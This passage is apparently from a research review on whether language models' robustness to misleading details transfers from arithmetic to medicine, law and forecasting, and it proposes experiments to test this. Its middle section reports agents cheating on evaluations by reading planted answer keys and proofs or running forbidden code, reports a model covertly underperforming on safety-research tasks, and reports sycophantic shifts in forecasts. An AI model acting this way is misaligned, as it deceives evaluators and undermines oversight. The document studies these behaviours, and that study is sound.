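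The more accurate models changed their answers less, with a correlation of about −0.95 between accuracy and change rate across the six models. The medical model MedGemma 27B got 87.1% of the original questions right and had a change rate of 16.0%, while OpenBioLLM 8B got 55.0% right and had a change rate of 59.3%. (The six models' rates average 36%, so they must be a different measure from the 20.3%, perhaps the share of questions on which at least one opening changed the answer.) A model that is guessing will change its answers often, whatever anyone adds to the question, so the correlation may not mean that accurate models are also robust.

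In a second test, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular wrong option right. One question asks for the starting dose of heparin, a drug against blood clots, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The answer is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, a calculation hardly more difficult than Natalia's problem. MedGemma doubled the man's weight, which correctly changed the answer to 3,000. But for a patient with an inflamed bowel, GPT-4o mini changed only the patient's sex, which did not change the right answer.

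Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded, and accuracy predicted success less well here. MiniMax M2.5 and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had almost the same accuracy, 82.9% and 81.6%, but MiniMax succeeded 25.3% of the time and the other model 10.0%. Success was almost unrelated to the difficulty of the original question (rank correlation 0.07). Language models judged how realistic the changes were, and no clinician checked their judgments.

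### From one diagnosis to a list of possibilities

A doctor has to think of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, without the options that a multiple-choice question provides. The list of these conditions is called a differential diagnosis. In 2025, Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on this task. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026), they gave the models 29 standard cases one stage at a time, and medical students scored the replies against a medical manual. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models did well at the final diagnosis and worse at the differential.

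We would expect this if models are more dependable when there is one right answer. But the differential diagnosis also comes earlier in a case, when there are fewer test results, so the two tasks differ in more than how easily answers can be checked. A student grading from a manual might also mark down a sensible suggestion that the manual leaves out.

The questions in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar approach keeps people from seeing that a problem needs a different one. OpenAI's o1 and models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek did poorly compared with physicians and were too confident in their answers. The results are good evidence that these models had this weakness, but because the researchers wrote the questions to catch it, we can't tell from them how often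 it would affect ordinary patients.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a separate study with nearly the same title as Deb Purkayastha's, tested 12 models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. With only one run each, they could have ranked among the best.

### Answers and proofs

In mathematics, researchers can compare final answers with full solutions in the same subject. By mid-2025, reasoning models did very well in competitions that check only the final answer, but their proofs were much worse. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), only two models, both versions of Gemini, wrote completely correct proofs for at least 60% of the easiest problems. Results were better in algebra and number theory than in some other areas.

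Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-5.5's proofs at the 2026 USA Math Olympiad were nearly perfect, and AI systems have gone on to prove famous open conjectures. The 2025 gap therefore did not show a permanent limit on what models can learn from problems with checkable answers. However, even GPT-5.5 tried to prove some false theorems.

### Agents that cheat on sums and elsewhere

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as opening files and running programs, which gives it more shortcuts than a model that only writes text. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents cheat. Across 25 scenarios, cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI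 Models* (2026).

In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), Gray Swan argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher. Whether cheating transfers in this way cannot be tested with a single overall cheating rate for each model.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating separately in ten kinds of work, including arithmetic. In the arithmetic task, a timed interview, the agent has to find the two prime factors of a number, or pick numbers from a list that add up to a target, without running code. It cheats if it runs code or reads an answer key that the researchers left among the files. The other tasks offer similar ways to cheat. An agent trying to prove an open conjecture can open a file with a claimed proof, one preparing a report for a client can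 read a competitor's version, and one fixing software can look up the existing fix. The table shows how often nine agents cheated, in percent.

| Agent | Hand computation | Maths research | Knowledge work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 92 | 100 | 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 80 | 82 | 45 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
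| Kimi K3 | 100 | 75 | 94 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 52 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 98 | 40 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 98 | 55 | 15 |

Six of the nine agents cheated on every hand computation, but their cheating rates on the software tasks ranged from 0% to 68%, so their behaviour in arithmetic would have been almost useless for predicting their behaviour in software. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least in arithmetic and least overall, which fits Gray Swan's claim, but it still opened the planted proof in 62% of its attempts at research mathematics. Across all nine agents, cheating on computations correlates at about 0.8 with cheating in protein design and in creative writing, but only at about 0.3 with cheating in software and in maths research. These figures are rough because there are only nine agents and six of them cheated on every computation.

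The temptations also differ in seriousness. A model may treat running a few lines of code to factor a number as harmless, but not copying a competitor's report. Developers may also have trained their models specifically not to look up existing software fixes, since that is a common way to cheat on programming benchmarks.

The software that connects a model to its files and tools, called a harness, can matter more than the choice of model. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark in a general-purpose harness instead of its developer's own, its average cheating rate, excluding the sycophancy test, rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Differences in test design may also explain why Gray Swan reports that GPT-6 Astra cheats less than 10% of the time, while its average in CheatBench is 47%.

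More capable models are not clearly more honest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that were trying to break into simulated computer systems under rules about what they could attack. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and how often they tried showed no clear trend with capability. The institute thinks the details of training have a large influence on this rate. Its figures are lower bounds, because the language model used to detect cheating may have missed some.

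A task's stated purpose can also affect how much of it a model completes. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding from November 2026 that the model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding work described as safety research and about 16% in matched work described as capabilities research.

### Scores that rise together

The best evidence for transfer is that models that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates reasoning problems at three levels of difficulty, and across the models it tested, accuracy on the easy problems correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on the hard ones. Easy scores therefore account for about 79% of the variation in hard scores. If you know nothing else about two models, the one that does better on easy problems will probably do better on hard ones.

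Forecasting is a test of open-ended reasoning. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, asks people and AI systems to estimate the probability of future events in areas such as health, technology and geopolitics. Nobody knows the answers yet, so a model cannot have memorised them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

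Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company came to take the bots seriously. A year earlier, the writer had doubted that language models could produce the insights forecasting needs, but changed their mind after models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This reasoning assumes that ability in mathematics transfers to forecasting. But the essay also credits the bots' success to how much research they can do. An agent can do in half an hour what would take the writer a week, and it can use historical base rates and detailed analysis where a person would rely on judgement. If this is right, bots may forecast as well as professionals even with worse judgement.

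The ten best bots were also picked from a field of 274. A team of all the bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, and four professionals beat every individual bot. Luck would inflate the top ten's result more if they were chosen for their scores on these same questions rather than on other ones.

Forecasts eventually get an answer key, when the events happen or fail to happen. The results are therefore strong evidence that models can do hard, unfamiliar work, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can ever score. They also measure only accuracy, and a model could be accurate on average while still shifting its estimates toward what the person asking wants to hear.

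In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues asked models for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without a sign of what the user believed or had invested in. They divided the shift in the average estimate by the largest shift possible in that direction, so a move from 60% to 64% for a user who hopes the event will happen counts as 10%. The shifts ranged from 9% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to 35% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Grok 4.7 cheated most overall, but its estimates shifted by only 11%.

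### Easy questions that stronger models fail

If the Rasch formula held exactly, a language model that solved hard questions would almost never fail easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). The questions covered addition, anagrams, city geography, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a conference timetable. The researchers measured difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail.

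Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but models that could solve very hard questions still failed some very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions less often declined to answer than earlier models did, and more often gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues introduce the problem with addition. A user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will be surprised when it fails at "Add 3913 and 92", and more surprised when "3913 + 92 =" works. Yet in their study, easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which the models rarely made mistakes and the people checking their answers rarely missed them. Someone who had tested these models only on easy sums would have found them dependable and could have wrongly expected the same on easy geography questions.

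None of the 32 models was a reasoning model, but *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found similar failures in reasoning models. These models could solve well-known puzzles but tended to fail versions that the researchers had made trivial, often in ways that suggested they had memorized the original. For example, a river crossing needs no planning if the boat holds everyone, but a model might still describe a series of trips, as in the usual puzzle. Changing the numbers in Natalia's problem would not reveal this habit, because that problem has no famous solution for a model to repeat.

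Some of these questions may be easy only for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that what is hard for people and what is hard for a model diverge as the model reasons for longer. With more reasoning, output length tracked human difficulty more closely, and longer outputs failed more often. The model's internal activity before it wrote anything predicted its failures better than human difficulty did.

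### Why accuracy can carry over without robustness

Bigger models with more training get more answers right in almost every subject, which is enough to make scores in different subjects rise together. Whether a model keeps its answer when something irrelevant changes may depend on narrower choices in its training. Two of the models Bedi and colleagues tested each scored 92.6% on the original medical questions. When the right option was missing, one lost 9 points and the other lost 34.

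*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found the same thing in a different kind of task. It tested whether models could follow ten slightly different versions of an instruction, and counted a success only if they followed all ten. Qwen3-14B was less accurate than the larger Qwen3-32B on the original instructions but more reliable across the variations. GPT-5, the most reliable model, scored 18.3% lower on this test than on the original instructions. A model could show a drop of this size without any special weakness, because one that follows each version 98% of the time, with independent errors, will follow all ten only 82% of the time.

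Even a high correlation in accuracy may not help much in choosing between good models. The 0.89 correlation in BeyondBench comes from comparing models of very different quality. Among models whose easy scores are only a third as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 0.55, assuming the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere.

Errors in grading can hide transfer that is real. If they are random and unrelated between the two tests,

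measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. It might be 0.9 for sums, where a program checks the answers, and 0.4 for medical advice, where a language model judges them. A true correlation of 0.8 between the two would then be measured as 0.48. A weak correlation between robustness on sums and on medical advice is therefore poor evidence against transfer, unless the medical test is known to be reliable.

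Errors that the two tests share have the opposite effect. If the same language model grades both and gives higher scores to confident, well-organised text, models that write this way will score well on both tests, and robustness will seem to carry over even if it does not. Adding more questions does not remove this bias. An answer key would expose it on sums, but the only check on medical advice is another judge, who may have the same bias.

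## Experiments that would test the transfer directly

Researchers have measured robustness on sums, on harder mathematics and in other fields, but seldom with the same models, the same disturbances and problems of equal difficulty. Zhao and colleagues, who studied how small transformers learn to add, warn against generalising from synthetic arithmetic and ask for tests on other tasks and model families. Such tests would have to decide between four explanations, each of which fits part of the evidence:

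- Robustness is a general trait. A model that ignores irrelevant details in sums also ignores them in patient notes.
- Robustness depends on model-relative difficulty. Every model is hard to mislead on tasks it finds easy and easy to mislead on tasks it often fails, whatever the subject.
- Robustness depends on how well developers checked answers in training. Strict checks don't reward shortcuts, so a model is more robust in mathematics than in subjects where a weak judge scored its answers.
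- Robustness is specific to each task. A model may have learned a sound method for one task and a shortcut for the next.

| Explanation | Two equally accurate models, one more robust on sums | Same model, harder problems | Same model and difficulty, stricter checks in training | Robustness training on sums alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trait | That model is also more robust elsewhere | Equally robust | Equally robust | Helps in every subject |
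| Difficulty | Equally robust elsewhere | Less robust | Equally robust | Helps on easy tasks in every subject |
| Checks in training | Equally robust elsewhere, if the checks were the same | Equally robust | More robust | Little help where checks were weak |
| Specific to each task | No pattern | No pattern | No pattern | Helps on sums only |

More than one explanation may be partly right, so a good experiment would estimate how much each contributes. The three experiments below would do this in different ways, and researchers have already tried parts of each.

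### What a robustness score has to measure

Psychologists say a test has construct validity when its scores support the claims people make from them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% came with evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning. Using it to predict robustness in medicine goes even further beyond what it tests.

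The two standard requirements that matter most here are convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree, so if robustness on sums and robustness on contracts reflect one trait, they should correlate across models. Discriminant validity means that a test does not simply measure something else, and for a robustness test the obvious alternative is accuracy.

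The closest existing study is weak on the latter. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six test sets, in 24 versions that differed in wording, number of examples, random noise and sampling settings. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and the researchers conclude that robustness comes mainly from mastering a task and much less from the model itself.

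This supports the difficulty explanation, but less strongly than the 92.4% suggests. A model that guesses changes its answers often, so some link with accuracy is inevitable. The researchers compared their results with a chance baseline, which the models far exceeded, but the baseline treats all questions in a set as equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the questions right and guesses between two options on the rest. Its accuracy is 95% and it is consistent on about 90% of questions, while the baseline would be 29%.

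The exceptions include BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The larger model was also much more robust on MMLU, where it was 6 points more accurate. We would expect a general trait to produce a difference that persists across tasks at similar accuracy.

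Consistency can also reward failure. In a separate set of results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4% on questions about financial tables and had the highest robustness of 14 models, 63%, because it was reliably wrong. A better measure is the added difficulty already used for the altered medical questions, which allows for how hard a task was to begin with:

added difficulty = log-odds of a right answer undisturbed − log-odds when disturbed

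A robust model has an added difficulty near zero.

### Crossing subject, difficulty and checkability

One experiment would give the same models tasks like these:

| | With an answer key | Judged by experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | Calculate a total | Write a proof in ordinary prose |
| **Medicine** | Calculate a drug dose | Recommend treatment for a patient with several illnesses |
| **Law** | Work out a notice period from a contract | Assess who would win a dispute over the contract |

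Each of the six tasks would have an easy version and a hard one, for example problems that a given model solves 90% and 60% of the time. That makes 12 cells, compared with four in the earlier table of difficulty and checkability. In every cell, the experimenters would add an irrelevant detail, plant a wrong step in the written reasoning, or have the user suggest a wrong answer. Jia and Mu ran a small version of this design when they compared two kinds of error on easy and hard sums.

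For each disturbance, the experimenters would then fit a regression to the added difficulty *L* for each model and task:

*L* = *a* + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*C* + *b*₄*S* + *u* + *w*

- *A* is the added difficulty that the same disturbance causes for that model on sums.
- *D* is how hard the undisturbed task is for the model, which holds accuracy constant.
- *C* is how strictly the developers checked answers to such tasks in training.
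- *S* is the logarithm of the model's size.
- *u* is a random intercept for each model, as in mixed-effects analysis.
- *w* is how far the model departs from its usual robustness on that particular task.

If robustness is a general trait, *b*₁ should be close to 1. If it is specific to each task, *b*₁ should be close to zero and *w* should vary a lot. *b*₂ should be positive if difficulty matters, and *b*₃ should be negative if strict checks help. Suppose two models each get 80% of the contract questions right, and a false suggestion adds 0.2 to the difficulty of sums for the first model and 1.2 for the second. If *b*₁ is 0.5, the suggestion should add 0.5 more difficulty on contracts for the second model than for the first. If the first then drops to 71%, the second should drop to about 60%. If *b*₁ is zero, both should drop equally.

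Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a reason to control for model size. A standard analysis of 4,395 models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard yields one dominant factor, which accounts for 72% of the variation that the tasks share and looks like a general ability. The factor rises with model size, and when Kearns added size to the analysis, it split into several narrower abilities. One of these mattered most for tasks that involve tracking changes, such as following shuffled objects. Size explained slightly less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, so calling the factor a proxy for size is a slight overstatement. Controlling for size could also hide a real trait, if larger models are more robust in general. The experimenters should therefore report *b*₁ with and without this control.

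Matching difficulty for each model takes a lot of work. Ten runs per problem are too few, because a model that solves a problem 80% of the time could easily succeed on six of them or on all ten. Rasch estimates of difficulty from many other models can help. Kordi and colleagues checked theirs on Qwen3 models not used to make the estimates, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. The runs that measure *D* should be separate from those that measure *L*, or the same lucky answers will affect both.

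The sums also have to be hard enough that each model makes some mistakes, which experimenters can ensure by using longer numbers. If a model gets 99.9% of the sums right with or without a disturbance, *A* is mostly noise. Exam questions are less suitable. As Bean and colleagues point out, AIME's writers choose numbers that students can handle without a calculator, so AIME scores do not predict how well a model calculates with larger ones.

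*C* is the hardest quantity to obtain, because companies seldom publish how they checked answers in training. The experiment would need open models with documented training, or models the experimenters train themselves.

### Planting a shortcut

Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts that models use on hard problems, but experimenters can plant a shortcut of their own. Suppose Natalia's problem has four options. An obvious cue would be an asterisk that appears beside the right option 90% of the time in the training data. A subtle cue would be the initial of the person's name, which would indicate the right option equally often. The same two cues would work in a medical question about a patient or a legal question about a party to a contract.

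After training, the model would answer some questions in which the cue is right and others in which it misleads. The use of the shortcut is then

accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when it misleads

If the accuracies are 80% and 50%, the difference is 30 points. *Think Twice* (2023) used a similar difference to measure how much question-answering models rely on misleading features. In that study, making a model rely less on such a feature often lowered its accuracy on new kinds of data, so experimenters should also track accuracy.

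The same 30 points can come from a model that uses the cue only when it cannot solve the problem, or from one that uses the cue instead of trying to solve it. The table is calculated on the assumption that a model with neither a solution nor a cue always answers wrongly.

| Habit | No cue | Cue is right | Cue misleads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the cue on 60% of problems it can't solve | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
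| Same habit, easier problems | 90% | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Uses the cue on 30% of all problems | 71% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Same habit, easier problems | 90% | 93% | 63% | 30 points |

Testing models at several levels of difficulty would show whether the gap depends on difficulty or reflects a general trait. If the gap grows as problems get harder, difficulty matters, and a test on easy sums would barely detect the habit. If the gap stays the same, and models with a large gap on sums also have a large one in medicine, that favours a general trait. Experimenters could test the effect of checks by training one copy of a model with a check that accepts only right answers and another with a check that also accepts whatever answer the cue indicates.

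The comparison of obvious and subtle cues builds on work by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023). *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, and varies the two separately in artificial data. Networks sometimes relied too heavily on a feature that was right 85% of the time, rather than one that was right 90% of the time, because the less accurate feature had a signal 64 times as strong. The experiments used small classifiers and image models, so the result may not hold for language models. It still shows why both cues must be right equally often in training. Otherwise a model might prefer the asterisk simply because it is more informative.

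*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports a related test. Small transformers learned to calculate expressions like (*a* − *b*) × *c*, keeping only the remainder after division by 38. When *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *a* and *b* are, so the subtraction is unnecessary. The models skipped the subtraction more often when the value of *c* allowed a shortcut like this. But skipping it is sound when *c* is 0, so the test would need cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

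*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that models can have large accuracy gaps even when the examples in the prompt contain no bias. Experimenters should therefore measure the gap before planting the cue and subtract it, so that they don't count it as following the cue.

Experimenters should also be careful about which answers they leave out. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) counts how often a misleading cue changes the answer on questions that the model got right without it. Selecting questions this way is reasonable because it happens before the cue appears. Keeping only the questions that a model gets right with the cue present would remove the failures the experiment is meant to find. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a case that this filter would remove, in which a model worked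 out the right value and then gave the cue's value as its answer.

### Training robustness on arithmetic alone

The most direct test of transfer would be to train a model to be robust on simple arithmetic and see what else improves. The training problems would contain disturbances (irrelevant clauses, wrong steps and false suggestions), and the model would be rewarded for correct answers. A control copy would train for just as long on the same problems without the disturbances. Both copies would then be tested on longer arithmetic problems, competition problems, proofs, and problems in medicine and law, all with the same kinds of disturbances.

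Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment of this kind with competition mathematics in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 500 problems, some with a flawed first step in the solution, and trained a control on the same problems without the flaws. Both models got 41% right on undisturbed problems. When the solution began with an error, the model trained on flaws got 24% right and the control 19%, slightly below the untrained model's 20%. The researchers conclude that exposure to flawed reasoning helps a model recover and that ordinary training may make it more vulnerable. However, each figure comes from only 100 problems, and detecting a real difference between 19% and 24% would take about 1,060 per group. The researchers also didn't test the models outside mathematics.

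A larger experiment did find transfer, though it started from general questions instead of sums. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not the user had suggested an answer. They trained a control model on the same number of tokens without the suggestions, then tested both models on new tasks and with other misleading prompt features. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt steered it toward that option.

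| Misleading feature | Before training | Control | Trained against suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests the option | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Irrelevant fact about the option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square marks the option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Flawed argument for the option | 67 | 72 | 59 |

The rate fell by an average of 37% across the eight features absent from training, compared with 12% for the control. Without the control, the whole improvement on the black square would seem to come from the robustness training. The flawed argument, the feature closest to a wrong step in the chain of thought, hardly became less effective. Chua and colleagues suggest that this feature leads the model to copy bad reasoning, whereas the others mostly draw the model towards an option. Training against one disturbance may therefore carry over more easily to a new subject than to a very different disturbance.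 The proposed experiment should test this by leaving one disturbance out of training.

Transfer from mathematics can be large and still hard to interpret. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on competition problems and made 10% of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to these. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, compared with 1% after the same training without the altered problems. But the test included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to decline nearly everything outside mathematics would have scored just as well.

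The proposed experiment has the same weakness if all the users' suggestions are wrong, because a model could pass by always disagreeing, so half of the suggestions should be right. Similarly, some of the added details should change the answer, and some of the planted steps should be correct.

Another copy of the model could be trained on hard mathematics. According to Kordi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that hard training data made models more consistent on similar questions than easy data did. If the same is true of robustness, training on sums might fail to carry over to harder problems simply because sums are too easy.

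### Grading without an answer key

Half of the tasks in the crossed experiment need expert graders. Suppose graders accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a disturbance lowers a model's true accuracy from 90% to 70%, the share of answers graders accept falls from 87.5% to 72.5%. The measured drop is 15 points instead of 20, so grading errors alone can make a model look more robust on work that is hard to check.

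To measure these errors, the experimenters could have doctors grade some of the dose calculations without the answer key, using the same procedure as for the treatment recommendations, and then compare the doctors' grades with the key. The resulting error rate could be used to correct the results for treatment recommendations if the doctors grade both tasks about equally reliably. They are probably less reliable on the recommendations, because a treatment plan, unlike a dose, may not have a single right answer.

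Graders should not know which model wrote a reply or whether its question contained a disturbance. A reply may reveal the disturbance by mentioning the irrelevant detail or thanking the user for the suggestion. One solution is to show graders only the undisturbed question and the final recommendation.

The experimenters could also imitate uncheckable work in training, since hiding the key from graders doesn't affect how the model learned the task. They could train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one according to the key and the other according to a judge without it. Helff and colleagues did something similar with their train puzzles. The new experiment would also measure how easily false suggestions and planted errors mislead each copy.

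Testing 30 models on 100 problems in each of the six expert-judged cells, with four versions of each problem, would produce 72,000 replies. At ten minutes each, experts would need 12,000 hours to grade them all, so a language model would probably have to grade most of them, with experts checking a random sample.

### How many problems and models

Suppose a disturbance makes a model fail 5% of problems in one group and 10% in another. The number needed in each group to detect the difference is

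*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *p̄* is their average, 7.5%. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 435 problems per group.

This assumes that the problems are independent, but versions of one template are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analyses a test set of 250 grade-school maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the translations of each problem as related multiplied the standard error by 1.88. The number of problems needed grows with the square of that factor, so if the same factor applied here, 435 would become about 1,540.

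Adding versions of the same templates helps much less than adding new templates. With *m* versions of each template and a correlation of *r* between them, the number of problems needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.5 and each template has 50 versions, as in GSM-Symbolic, each group needs about 11,100 problems from 222 templates. Even with unlimited versions, each group would need 218 templates.

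An experiment needs fewer problems if it compares two models on the same ones, because both models tend to fail the hard ones. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them problem by problem halves the number needed. (Miller puts the saving at a third, but Miller's figures imply a half.) Comparing two differences takes more problems. Testing whether difficulty has 5 points more effect in medicine than in mathematics requires four groups, each about twice as large as the two needed to detect a single 5-point difference.

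For the regression, the number of models is probably the tighter limit. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between robustness on simple arithmetic and robustness on other problems takes about 29 models, plus one for each variable held constant. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Models from one family share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

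### Fixing the predictions beforehand

With several subjects, disturbances and levels of difficulty, some result will support almost any explanation. The experimenters should therefore publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data, including what would count as a refutation. An estimate that is merely not significant would not be enough, because an experiment that is too small also produces one. The whole confidence interval has to exclude effects large enough to matter. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

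- The general-trait explanation fails if the 95% interval for *b*₁ lies entirely below 0.2. Models that differ greatly on sums would then hardly differ elsewhere at equal accuracy.
- The difficulty explanation fails if a disturbance adds nearly the same difficulty, within 0.2, to problems that a model solves 90% of the time and to those it solves 60% of the time.
- The explanation based on checks fails if the copy trained with a weak judge is as robust as the one trained with the key, even though the judge often accepted shortcuts.
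- The task-specific explanation fails if robustness training on sums reduces the added difficulty in medicine and law at least half as much as it does on sums, relative to the control.
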